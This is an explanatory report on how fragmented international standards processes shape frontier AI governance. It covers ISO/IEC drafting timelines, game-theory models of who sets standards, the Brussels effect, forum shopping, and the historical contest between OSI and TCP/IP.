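# How fragmented international standards processes shape frontier AI governance

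## What AI standards are, who writes them and how long it takes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that developers build on them. Standards bodies, regional blocs, national and state governments, diplomatic forums and AI companies are all writing rules for frontier AI, and no common authority reconciles them. Which rules become the norm, meaning that others copy, cite or comply with them, depends partly on who has to agree to a draft, how many votes it must pass and how long that takes.

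A standard is a document of rules or guidelines that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or a contract makes it binding. A standards body is an organisation that develops such documents through a formal consensus procedure. Two of the largest are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Their members are national standards institutes. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI called JTC 1/SC 42.

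*Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for ISO and IEC technical work, defines consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, after an effort to take all views into account. Consensus does not require unanimity. A committee's leaders judge whether opposition is sustained. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but may proceed if they fail. A determined minority can therefore delay a text and can appeal, but it cannot veto the text.

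ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, sorts AI standards by function. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which requires an organisation to set up roles, risk processes and a cycle of improvement. ISO/IEC 42005 offers a method for assessing the impact of an individual system. Other standards define the data formats and control points that let machine learning work inside a 5G network. These are interconnection standards, which let products work together, and each user gains when others adopt the same one. Much of what governments want for frontier AI falls under safety standards, which aim to limit harm to other people. Because the adopter bears the cost and others get much of the benefit, adoption usually needs outside pressure.

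### How a voluntary text gains force

The most direct pressure comes from law. A legislature can set a general duty and leave the detail to a standard that the law or a regulator cites. The European Union has formalised this arrangement. European bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and a firm that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirement it covers. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed-door dialogue on AI governance at which one contributor described a general pattern in which public debate leads to principles, principles to regulation, regulation to standards that show how to carry it out, and standards to assurance and sometimes certification.

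Certification can also work without a law behind it. A company asks an independent auditor to check it against ISO/IEC 42001 and shows the certificate to customers, investors or insurers. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out the competence such auditors need. Because ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation's processes, the certificate is weak evidence of how any particular model behaves. Buyers can also write a standard into a contract, which makes departing from it a breach. A ministry can make certification a condition of a tender, and a bank can require it of a software supplier, who may pass the requirement on to the developer of the underlying model.

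Trade law gives international standards a further advantage. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government writing a technical regulation (a binding rule on products) must check whether a relevant international standard exists or is close to completion. If so, it must use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. The government is exempt if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems.

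ISO/IEC list the six principles that a WTO committee has laid down for deciding whether a standard is international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Being early is not among them, and a company's own safety rules would fail several. The slow procedure therefore gives a standard an international status that faster authors cannot easily get.

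How much this matters for AI is less clear. The agreement binds governments but places no duty on developers. It also covers products but not services, so it is uncertain whether it applies to models that customers use over the internet. And a government that considers an international standard too weak for its safety aims can argue that the exception applies.

### Who writes the rules

The table sets the main kinds of author side by side. The membership figures for the standards bodies come from ITU.

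| Author | Kind of body | Members | Decision rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC (JTC 1/SC 42) | International standards bodies, joint AI committee | 48 participating national bodies | Consensus on drafts, then votes; one country, one vote | International Standards, specifications, reports |
| ITU | UN agency | 194 states; over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations | Consensus in study groups; states decide on texts with regulatory implications | Recommendations |
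| IEEE | Professional association of engineers | Individual practitioners and companies | Ballot with a 75% approval threshold | Standards and practice guides |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | AI committee of two European standards bodies | Over 300 experts from more than 20 countries | Consensus on drafts, then weighted votes of national bodies | European standards, some of them harmonised |
| Legislatures and regulators | Public authorities | Lawmakers or officials of one jurisdiction | Each jurisdiction's own procedure | Laws, regulations, guidance |
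| G7 and similar forums | Diplomatic groups | Governments | Agreement among the governments | Declarations, codes of conduct |
| AI companies | Private firms | None | Internal decision | Frontier safety frameworks, technical protocols |

A frontier safety framework, in the last row, is a company's published rules for testing its own models for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. The company can issue or change its framework without anyone else's consent.

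### One slow body, or several that disagree

Slowness and fragmentation are separate problems, though discussions of AI governance often treat them as one. A single body with no rival can be slow, because members who share an aim may still need three years to agree on wording. Standards-setting is fragmented when several bodies make rules on the same subject and no common authority reconciles them, which can happen even if they all work fast. The two problems also need different remedies. Shorter ballot periods help a slow committee but don't reconcile incompatible drafts from two committees. Merging the committees might remove the incompatibility, but it would probably slow the work because more parties would have to agree.

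One speaker at the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise distinguished genuine divergence from apparent divergence, which arises when actors head in the same direction at different speeds. The two are easy to confuse from outside. Suppose one country already requires developers to report serious incidents while its neighbour is still drafting the same duty. Time alone may close that gap, but not if the two countries define a serious incident differently. Participants thought that most present divergence concerned language and infrastructure and that the underlying goals were similar, although a forum devoted to cooperation is likely to attract people who see it that way.

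*Decoding AI Governance*, the draft report under discussion at that dialogue, sorts policy instruments into layers by how abstract they are, and found that the number of layers grew from eight to 15 between 2020 and 2025. An earlier study by Digital Policy Alert (2024), an independent repository of policy changes, compared eleven AI rulebooks and warned that increasingly entrenched differences in rules could split the world market into isolated regional blocs. For May 2026 alone, *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Giardini, 2026) recorded a provisional agreement in the EU to amend its AI rules, Chinese implementation opinions on the development of AI agents, and Canadian privacy authorities' findings from their investigation of OpenAI.

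Such counts measure activity better than conflict. Eleven rulebooks based on the same principles may be easier to satisfy together than two that contradict each other on a single definition. The counts can also be too low if they leave out rules that do not mention AI. According to the Internet Society, Tommaso Giardini of Digital Policy Alert believes that laws on data protection, intellectual property and content moderation fundamentally shape how developers can train and deploy AI systems. The Internet Society itself blames the lack of coordination among governments for compliance costs that smaller companies struggle to bear.

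Disagreement between jurisdictions also affects work within the standards bodies. ISO and IEC instruct their committees to consider at the start whether one solution could work in all the major markets. A committee may write a limited number of options into the standard where laws or market conditions differ. If no global solution is feasible, the project should not go ahead as an International Standard.

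### From proposal to publication

The ISO and IEC procedure has just changed. Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, told ISO's committees that one common rulebook would replace the previous edition and its separate supplements on 5 October 2026.

Under ISO/IEC's new rules, a project may begin with an optional preliminary stage, when a committee can explore an immature subject for up to 24 months. The project formally starts with a proposal, which can come from a national body, another committee or certain partner organisations, among others. The proposer nominates a project leader and should make every effort to supply a first working draft. A proposer who supplies one can shape the standard's structure and vocabulary before anyone has voted. The committee's participating members then have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens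 the period. Approval requires the support of two-thirds of the members who vote, and at least five members (four in a small committee) must promise to provide experts.

Those experts prepare the working draft. When they reach consensus, the draft goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may circulate further drafts until the chair finds that consensus exists. The chair can skip this committee stage if the experts already agree.

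The draft then goes to enquiry, a 12-week vote among all national bodies. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. A draft that passes and needs no technical change can go straight to publication. Otherwise, the text is usually revised and put to a final six-week vote under the same thresholds, in which members can accept or reject it but can no longer change its substance. Publication follows within six weeks.

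By default, the voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, roughly a quarter of a three-year project, and drafting takes far longer. Under its previous rules, ISO assigned projects to tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months, counted from when members approved the proposal. In ISO's planner for these tracks, the steps from preparing the enquiry draft for circulation to publication take about 13 months on both the 24-month and 36-month tracks. That leaves about 11 months for drafting on the 24-month track and 23 on the 36-month track. Experts settle most of their technical disagreements during drafting, so a short track suits subjects on which they already largely agree.

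Committees can misjudge how long a standard will take, even on settled subjects. In November 2023, ISO/TC 154 registered a revision of ISO 7372, a directory of trade data elements, with 24 months to finish. After a February 2024 meeting where the project leader thought this was too short, the committee extended the period to 36 months, with publication due in November 2026 (*change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)*, 2024).

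The new Directives replace this choice of tracks with target dates that each committee sets within a common limit. The central office cancels a project that does not reach the enquiry stage within 30 months and the final approval stage within 36, though a committee can obtain one extension of up to 12 months. JISC/JSA (2026), the Japanese standards organisations, explain that the limit also applies to projects already under way, and that those with an extension move automatically to 36 plus 12 months. The limit does not cover the preliminary stage, the vote on the proposal, the final vote or publication. With the full time for each of these and the extension, a standard could take more than six years under the rules, though few projects would use every allowance. The usual estimate of 18 to 36 months, which ITU repeats, still leaves out any exploratory work before the proposal.

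### Shorter routes

A committee can shorten the process in several ways. Under the older rules, a project that went directly from an accepted proposal to the enquiry vote could finish in as little as nine months, according to course material in Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*. This required a nearly complete draft at the start.

A committee can also publish a lesser document. ISO/IEC allow a Technical Specification where a subject is still under development. It skips the enquiry and needs a two-thirds majority in one eight-week ballot. A Publicly Available Specification, meant for an urgent market need, needs only a simple majority in a ballot of the same length, but it lapses after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. Both types may contain requirements. The drawback of the lower threshold is that a committee may publish competing specifications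 on the same subject, so faster publication can cause some fragmentation even within a single standards body.

The remaining route, until recently called "fast track", brings in a finished text from outside. A participating member, a committee secretariat or a partner organisation can propose an existing document. An industry consortium can also apply for "Recognized Submitter" status and then propose its own. The committee holds a four-week ballot on whether to begin, and the document then goes directly to the 12-week enquiry vote. With six weeks for publication, the formal steps take about five months.

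This route lets an outside organisation that has written a usable text early turn it into an International Standard without giving up much control over the wording. If the comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends. The organisation can stipulate in advance that the document must not then pass into the ordinary process, where a committee could rewrite it. National bodies therefore have to take the text more or less as it stands or go without it. The organisation keeps the copyright in its original version and may keep responsibility for maintaining the document.

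### How far the models move in the meantime

Whether 18 or 36 months is slow depends on how fast the technology changes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks within reach would become about 23 times as long over an 18-month process (4.5 doublings) and 512 times as long over a 36-month process (nine doublings).

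This arithmetic illustrates the gap in pace and is not a forecast. The rate may fall, and small differences in it compound. With a doubling every seven months, the same two processes would span about 2.6 and 5.1 doublings, and the multiples would drop to about six and 35. Even so, the models would have changed considerably between the first draft and the final vote. The gap can keep growing after publication, because ISO/IEC lets a committee declare a first edition stable for up to five years, or 15 doublings at the four-month rate, although the committee may start a revision sooner.

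As AI systems complete longer tasks, some kinds of standard become obsolete faster than others. A requirement that a developer assign responsibility for risk and review its procedures each year could remain useful with little change after task length has doubled nine times. A list of test questions, or a numerical threshold for dangerous capability, might be obsolete after two doublings. A three-year procedure is therefore least suited to the standards that would bear most directly on frontier models. ITU found that adoption of formal AI standards remains the exception, while companies face a patchwork of faster, unofficial industry frameworks. Under ISO/IEC rules, if a standard is likely to arrive so late that the market will have adopted an alternative, the committee has to cancel the project or turn it into another kind of document.

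## Why a slow or divided process might hand influence to faster actors

While a committee spends three years on a standard, someone else can publish a usable one. Whether other actors follow it depends on what they gain by matching it and what they lose by switching. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcomes depend on what others do, can model this with two players and a few numbers.

### When following is cheap

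Suppose jurisdictions A and B each have their own standard for the same product. Both gain if they settle on one, because their companies' products then work together, but each prefers its own. The table gives invented values for the four possible outcomes.

| | B chooses A's standard | B chooses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses A's standard | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Each gets 1 |
| A chooses B's standard | Each gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

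This is a coordination game. If the two governments choose at the same time, either match is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. But they have no way to tell which match to aim for.

A third, mixed equilibrium describes that uncertainty. Each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the two standards. Let q be the probability that B chooses A's standard. A's expected payoff is 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q if it chooses its own standard and q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q if it chooses B's. These are equal when q = 1/3, so B chooses its own standard with probability 2/3, and by symmetry so does A. They match with probability 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9 and mismatch with probability 5/9. Each side's expected payoff is 1 + 2/3 = 5/3.

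If A commits first and B sees this, B gets 2 by following and 1 by diverging, so B follows and A gets 3. If B had committed first, it would have received the 3. The faster side therefore gains more, but the follower's 2 is still more than the 5/3 it could expect if both chose simultaneously. For this reason, a slow government may willingly accept a rival's text.

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives an example of mismatched standards. When much of Baltimore burned in the early twentieth century, fire companies came from as far as New York, but most had to stand idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants.

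The advantage in the game comes from commitment, and publishing a standard is not enough to commit to it. If B expects A to redraft its standard next year, B can hold out for one it prefers. Laws in force and protocols already running in millions of products are strong commitments, while drafts and policies that a company can rewrite on its own are weak ones.

### When following is expensive

Now suppose that adopting the other side's standard lowers the follower's payoff by 2. If A commits first, B gets 2 − 2 = 0 by matching and 1 by diverging, so B diverges and A gains nothing by moving early. With these payoffs, B follows only if the reduction is less than 1.

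The two jurisdictions would still have a higher combined payoff if they matched (3 + 0 rather than 1 + 1). A could get B to match by paying it between 1 and 2, or by reducing B's payoff from diverging by more than 1, for example by closing its market to products that do not comply. Both options require money or power, which A does not gain just by acting early.

Even an interconnection standard can follow this pattern, as electrical plugs show. According to Büthe and Mattli, countries with the same household voltage still use different plugs because a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in every building. A standard has the best chance of adoption before users have built much on the alternatives.

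The cost of following safety standards does not fade in the same way, because a developer pays for compliance with every new model. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, distinguish the two situations by the type of externality, which is an effect of one party's choice on others. A network externality, the gain that users get when others join the same network, creates a coordination problem. Harm to third parties, such as pollution, creates a Prisoners' Dilemma, where each party does better by not restraining itself even though all would be better off if everyone showed restraint.

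An early mover can end up worse off in this dilemma, as a second set of invented numbers shows. Suppose mandatory testing of AI models costs the jurisdiction that requires it 3 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of two jurisdictions, A and B, since accidents can cross borders. If both require testing, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only A requires it, A gets 2 − 3 = −1 while B gets 2. B does better without the requirement whatever A does. A therefore loses by going first, whereas in the earlier game it only failed to gain. A would still act alone if testing cost less than the benefit of 2 it gets at home, which may be why some governments regulate without waiting for others, though their example gives the rest no reason to follow.

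Abbott and Snidal also distinguish physical or technological externalities from those that arise from government policy. They argue that the resulting combinations typically lead to different mixes of public and private governance, at national, regional or global level. On this reasoning, a private consortium can often manage a protocol for messages between AI agents, because every user has a motive to comply. A developer has no such motive to comply with a duty to delay releasing a dangerous model, so somebody has to enforce it.

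Many rules for frontier AI combine the two. Once the law requires a developer to report its safety tests, using one reporting format costs less than using five, so the choice of format becomes a coordination game again. An early text might then become the reference for how companies comply, even though it had no influence on the decision to require reporting.

### Being early inside a slow body

The fast actor discussed so far works outside the committee. Büthe and Mattli argue that influence inside it depends on how well a country's domestic institutions fit the international body, which they call institutional complementarity.

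ISO and IEC drafts grow more specific at each stage, and under the procedures that Büthe and Mattli examined, a committee could not reopen a completed stage unless members rejected the draft outright. Companies therefore had to learn of a project early and support their objections with technical reasons, or the committee could overrule them. They also needed a united national position, because if companies from one country asked for different things, the committee could not satisfy that country by accommodating any one of them.

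European countries usually have a single national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes information down to companies and combines their views. CEN and CENELEC let these countries agree on a common position before the international work begins. The United States has several dozen general standards organisations and several hundred specialised ones. They compete with one another, earn much of their income by selling their standards, and share information about international projects only with their members.

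Büthe and Mattli tested this with a survey in 2001 and 2002, which drew 1,385 responses from standards managers and experts in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More than 11% of European firms but fewer than 7% of American ones typically heard of a forthcoming standard at the preliminary stage. By the enquiry vote, the last point at which a firm could affect the content, 83% of European firms and just under 70% of American ones had heard of it. After controlling for export orientation, switching costs and other factors, Büthe and Mattli found that a European firm was almost seven percentage points more likely than an American one to be involved often, and that a firm's size made no difference.

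In the survey, American firms said the first proposals for international standards differed from their current practice more often than European firms did. On a five-point frequency scale, American firms averaged 2.42 and European firms 2.06. The gap is statistically significant but modest, since 2 meant "sometimes". It counts against the idea that international standards simply record the practice of the largest market or the biggest companies, because American firms should then have found the first proposals close to what they already made. However, the answers are self-reported and about 25 years old, and none of the five industries was software.

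In accounting standards, the pattern is reversed. Büthe and Mattli's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), which summarises their later book, reports that American institutions fit the international accounting board better and that American interests tend to prevail. This strengthens the case, because the overall power of the United States and Europe cannot explain why each wins in a different field.

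Governments can also deliberately improve the fit between their domestic rule-making and international institutions. Eaton and Fuchs, of Humboldt University Berlin, apply the theory to the rise of Chinese actors in digital standards and argue that it implies rising powers have a strong incentive to do so.

Büthe and Mattli's theory has an important limit for AI because they developed it for fields with one recognised and largely uncontested rule-maker. In AI, several bodies claim that role. A country whose institutions fit ISO perfectly may prevail there but find that companies have adopted another text, and American developers that are poorly placed to influence ISO may have good reason to work elsewhere.

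### How a large market exports its rules

A jurisdiction with a large market can spread its rules without winning any committee vote. The legal scholar Anu Bradford set out this theory in a 2012 paper and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Bradford gives five conditions:

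- The market is too large for companies to abandon.
- The regulator has the capacity to write workable rules and enforce them.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Demand is inelastic, so the rules do not drive buyers or sellers away.
- Compliance is indivisible, meaning that separate versions for different markets would cost too much.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt these conditions to AI. They widen the first to include other features of the market, such as whether a few multinational companies dominate it, and turn the last into a comparison of profits. A company that already complies in the EU will sell the same product elsewhere if

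R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D.

R₁ and R₂ are the revenues outside the EU from the compliant and non-compliant versions, and V₁ and V₂ are the compliance costs that vary with sales. F is the fixed cost of meeting other jurisdictions' rules with a separate version, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. A strict rule can therefore spread if D is large, or if foreign customers will pay more for a product they trust.

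For AI, D depends on which stage of development the rule affects. If compliance requires changes to a model's training, a second version requires a second line of development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. A label telling users that they are talking to a machine costs almost nothing to show in one region and omit in another, so Siegmann and Anderljung expected only a weak effect from most transparency duties. They thought an effect was likely for some general-purpose models, depending on whether the law covered them and whether compliance required early forking.

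Their forecast concerned the AI Act as the European Commission had proposed it a year earlier, in 2021. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market for AI, and thought a Brussels effect was likely for parts of the law, especially for medical devices and some systems that manage workers. They expected less of an effect for credit scoring and government uses, where suppliers tend to serve one region. Companies could also bring products to the EU later, which would weaken the inelasticity on which the theory depends.

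Foreign governments may also copy EU rules into their own law. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways this can happen: governments adopt the EU text as a blueprint, the EU promotes it in international bodies, companies that already comply lobby for it at home, or the EU attaches it to trade. The evidence for these routes is uneven, and they found the lobbying route demonstrated for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme.

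Speed plays a limited role in this account. Siegmann and Anderljung see an advantage in regulating first, and they expected it to help the EU text serve as a blueprint. But an early law from a small market would not meet Bradford's first condition, and an early law weaker than everyone else's would give companies no stricter standard to apply abroad. China regulated recommendation algorithms before the EU did, but Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that companies would apply its rules elsewhere, because many already sell a separate product in China.

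A large market can also lose this influence if it is divided internally. Siegmann and Anderljung cite food safety, where EU standards have not spread in this way, partly because rules differ among member states and each version covers a smaller market. The proposed AI Act avoided that problem by preventing member states from going beyond the common rules.

### Choosing the forum

Forum shopping means taking an issue to the body most likely to give the result one wants. It is possible only where rule-making is fragmented. Scholars of international relations call a set of institutions with overlapping mandates a regime complex.

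The bodies that write AI standards differ enough that the choice between them matters. A government with many allies has a reason to prefer ISO, where each country has one vote. A company may prefer IEEE, which it can join directly, or a consortium that it founded. It can also agree on wording with a few like-minded firms and then submit the finished text to ISO and IEC through their process for outside documents.

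Even if a large developer never leaves a standards committee, members who know it could take its protocol elsewhere have a reason to give it what it wants. But those who lose the argument can also reopen the question in another body, which makes every text less final. Forum shopping thus helps a fast actor find a quick venue, but it also weakens the commitment that would have made others follow.

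It also has practical limits, because ISO and IEC coordinate their work so that only one of them issues a standard on a given matter, and because following several bodies at once is expensive. Büthe and Mattli report that American companies often complain about the fees of all the domestic organisations in their industry, and smaller companies and poorer countries have even less to spend. Overlapping forums therefore tend to favour those who can afford to attend them all.

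Instead of forum shopping to change a rule, companies can avoid it by moving the activity to a jurisdiction whose existing rules are more permissive, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, thinks technology companies are prone to do this, and many people who want global rules for AI give it as their reason.

### One forum or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to examine whether AI needs one central organisation. They found that efficiency and political power favour centralisation, but that a central institution risks being slow and brittle, and that it is difficult to attract members while making strict rules. They thought much depends on how the institution is designed.

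The case for a single forum follows from the games above. A central body can announce which standard to match, removing the 5-in-9 chance of a mismatch. If it has authority over its members, it can also punish those who leave the burden of safety to others. And if its decision is final, nobody gains by taking the question elsewhere.

Divided standards have been costly in trade. Büthe and Mattli cite an estimate that by 1998 divergent national standards were costing the United States $20–40 billion in lost sales. They also describe a design standard for skis that a Japanese product safety association adopted in 1986 at the request of the country's young ski industry. No foreign manufacturer met it, and the official justification was that Japanese snow was different. Japan dropped the standard after the American and European governments started a trade dispute, but by then the season's sales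 were effectively over, too late to undo what the Japanese industry had gained by acting first.

The case for several forums is strongest when nobody knows the right rule. Maas, one of the three who wrote the 2020 paper, returned to the subject in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. According to Chesterman's review essay, the book presents fragmented governance as a chance for institutions to experiment and learn from one another. Maas also draws on the British scholar David Collingridge's dilemma that acting early is easy but uncertain, while waiting makes the risks clearer but harder to address. With several bodies, one can act early while another waits, and a mistake by one does not bind the others.

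Having several bodies also makes it more likely that at least one produces a usable text. If three bodies work independently and each has an even chance of finishing a usable text within two years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 7 in 8, compared with 1 in 2 for a single body. The chance that two or more succeed, leaving users with competing texts, is 1 in 2. The benefit is smaller in practice, because the same governments, companies and experts sit in many of these bodies, and a dispute among them can stall all the bodies at once.

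Chesterman finds the hopeful reading of fragmentation too generous. He objects that Maas writes of what "we" should do about AI without explaining why those who hold power would do it. A few private companies make many of the most important decisions, including what to build and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but only called on companies to respect human rights. Chesterman thinks governments still have some power, however, and cites American export controls on advanced chips as evidence that a state can restrict what developers need.

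He also questions how global the existing initiatives are. A UN advisory body, for which he was principal researcher, estimated in 2024 that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none. Having many forums does not by itself give more countries a say. A central organisation might not do better, since an ambitious one found neither support nor funding at the 2024 UN summit.

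The harm from fragmentation depends on the task. While researchers are still working out how to test a frontier model, rival methods are useful, and a premature common standard could lock in a poor one. Fragmentation does more harm in enforcement, because a developer can exploit the gap between two authorities even if both use good methods. Cihon and colleagues recommended watching closely whether a fragmented system was organising itself or was simply inadequate.

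### What to look for in the cases

These theories lead to three expectations that real cases can support or contradict.

If the coordination game describes standard-setting well, the first usable text becomes the reference. Later documents are then likely to borrow its definitions and structure, and companies are likely to cite it even where no law requires them to. Direct borrowing is stronger evidence of this than resemblance alone because, as Siegmann and Anderljung warn, it is hard to tell whether other jurisdictions copied the EU or responded to the same need. A later text that displaced an earlier one of similar quality would be evidence against this prediction, particularly if both were easy to adopt.

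Market size or control of the technology may matter more than speed. Cases where the same actor was both early and powerful fit either explanation, so the most informative cases are those in which the first actor was weak or the powerful actor came late. Büthe and Mattli's work also raises the possibility that neither speed nor power decided the outcome, and that the winner was better organised for the forum.

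Division among public authorities would probably also leave companies' own rules in place. Developers need some procedure for testing and releasing models while governments disagree, and by default they use their own. If so, companies should change their frontier safety frameworks mainly on their own initiative while the disagreement lasts. This prediction would be wrong if one determined jurisdiction could change what developers do everywhere while the others still argued, or if company rules were just as likely to survive where public authorities had agreed.

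## Two earlier contests: the internet protocols and the GSM mobile standard

Two contests in communications technology between the 1970s and the 1990s give these expectations a first test. In the first, ISO designed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols (rules by which computers exchange data). Most governments backed OSI, but it lost to TCP/IP, the protocols the internet runs on. In the second, a committee of European telephone administrations was deadlocked after five years but later produced GSM, the first global mobile standard.

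### One rejection, two rival projects

Both OSI and TCP/IP grew out of packet switching, which breaks a message into packets that travel separately until the receiving computer reassembles them. As Russell (2013) recounts in *The Internet That Wasn't*, engineers in the 1970s disagreed about how packets should travel. Many researchers favoured datagrams, which need no prior connection between sender and receiver. IBM and the European telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which imitate a telephone call and suited their existing businesses.

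In 1975 an international working group led by the American researcher Vint Cerf agreed on a datagram protocol and submitted it to the CCITT, the telephone administrations' standards committee, now part of ITU. The CCITT rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The two had published the design behind TCP/IP in 1974, and at ARPA they could develop it with a small group of contractors paid by the agency.

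Many of the remaining members went to ISO. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed a new ISO committee on network standards, with American and French support. They wanted other manufacturers to be able to compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. One formal body's refusal therefore led to two projects, each in a forum where its members expected more support.

### Committee drafts and running code

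The OSI committee held its first full meeting in early 1978, with dozens of delegates from ten countries. Its chairman, Charles Bachman, proposed a reference model that divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as e-mail at the top. Separate groups could then write the protocols for each layer, but every proposal had to pass through four stages, from working draft to International Standard.

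Any interested party could take part in developing OSI, including companies with a reason to delay it. John Day, a member of the American delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives expertly exploited disputes among the other participants. The computer and telephone engineers never settled their argument over datagrams and virtual circuits, so they included both in OSI as options, which made it larger and more complex. ISO published the reference model in 1984, seven years after the British proposal. Manufacturers still could not build products from it without standards for the individual protocols, which came later.

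By then TCP/IP was in daily use. The Defense Department had adopted it as a standard in 1980. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, the ARPANET, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. Defense agencies also paid researchers to write TCP/IP software for popular operating systems, including a version of Unix, and networks funded by the National Science Foundation brought TCP/IP to universities.

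From 1986 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) oversaw the internet protocols. *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006) credits the engineer David Clark with the line that came to represent the IETF's method: "We reject: kings, presidents, and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." ISO doesn't require unanimity either, so rough consensus is less of a difference between the two bodies than it may seem. But unlike ISO, the IETF had no national ballots.

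The larger difference was that the IETF relied on running code. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Ken Olsen's impact on the Internet*, describes a process in which several implementations had to work together and a specification moved very slowly from experimental to mandatory. In this participant's experience, nearly all other standards come from committees that publish first and correct the text in later revisions. The IETF's advantage was that people could use the software before final approval, which was not especially quick.

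### A mandate without products

OSI's supporters had good reason to be confident in the 1980s. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government actively opposed adopting the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. OSI also had a leading advocate in General Motors, whose dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers used largely incompatible equipment.

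The US government backed both sets of protocols. In 1985 the National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department officially accepted the advice. A year later the National Bureau of Standards brought together 19 government organisations to write a profile, a purchasing specification that listed the OSI protocols agencies should ask for. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* reports that Defense officials contributed heavily to the profile because their work with TCP/IP had made them better informed than other agencies. In a 1987 memo, one of their leaders set out a plan to make OSI the department's only mandatory set of protocols within two years of the profile's approval. He also called the OSI protocols experimental because so few people had experience of operating them.

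The Commerce Department issued the profile as a federal standard in 1988. The protocols became mandatory in federal solicitations and contracts for network products on 15 August 1990, according to *FIPS 146-1*, a later edition published after the bureau was renamed NIST.

The rule was weaker than it seemed. It did not require agencies to move all their systems to OSI or to use OSI exclusively. Few OSI products were on sale while officials were drafting the rule, and the choice among OSI protocols confused buyers, so agencies kept buying TCP/IP products that they knew worked. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, a non-profit whose job was to test OSI products, chose TCP/IP for an internal network in 1987 because the computer maker Sun Microsystems did not yet support OSI.

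The mandate lasted less than five years. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) announced that agencies no longer had to specify OSI protocols and could use any open, voluntary standards, including those of the IETF.

### How much was due to speed

Russell thinks OSI's openness destroyed it, because procedures that gave everyone a say also let everyone object. Delegates argued even over the difference between "will comply" and "should comply". The internet's designers had an easier task. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message in which Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's later book as arguing that they had to satisfy only one customer, the Defense Department.

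Price also helped TCP/IP. Manufacturers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO, one at a time, whereas public subsidy had made TCP/IP free to implement. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that a company's head of computing faced a choice between something free that "you just have to load" and something more complete but expensive.

Chiappa (2013), who followed the events at first hand, accepts most of the history in Russell's article but thinks it dwells too much on the standards process. In *OSI*, his comment on the article, he gives more weight to TCP/IP's head start in deployment. If one network has 100 members and its rival has ten, a newcomer can reach ten times as many people by joining the first, even if the second has the better design. Each newcomer who joins the larger network for this reason widens the gap.

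*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), by Faveri, Shank and colleagues, a report from CEIMIA, an AI research centre in Montreal, gives the American government much of the credit for the success of TCP/IP. The government adopted the protocol in its own networks and, the report argues, used its purchasing power to help it win. This account is right about the ARPANET and the research subsidies, but it is hard to reconcile with the general federal purchasing rule, which favoured OSI.

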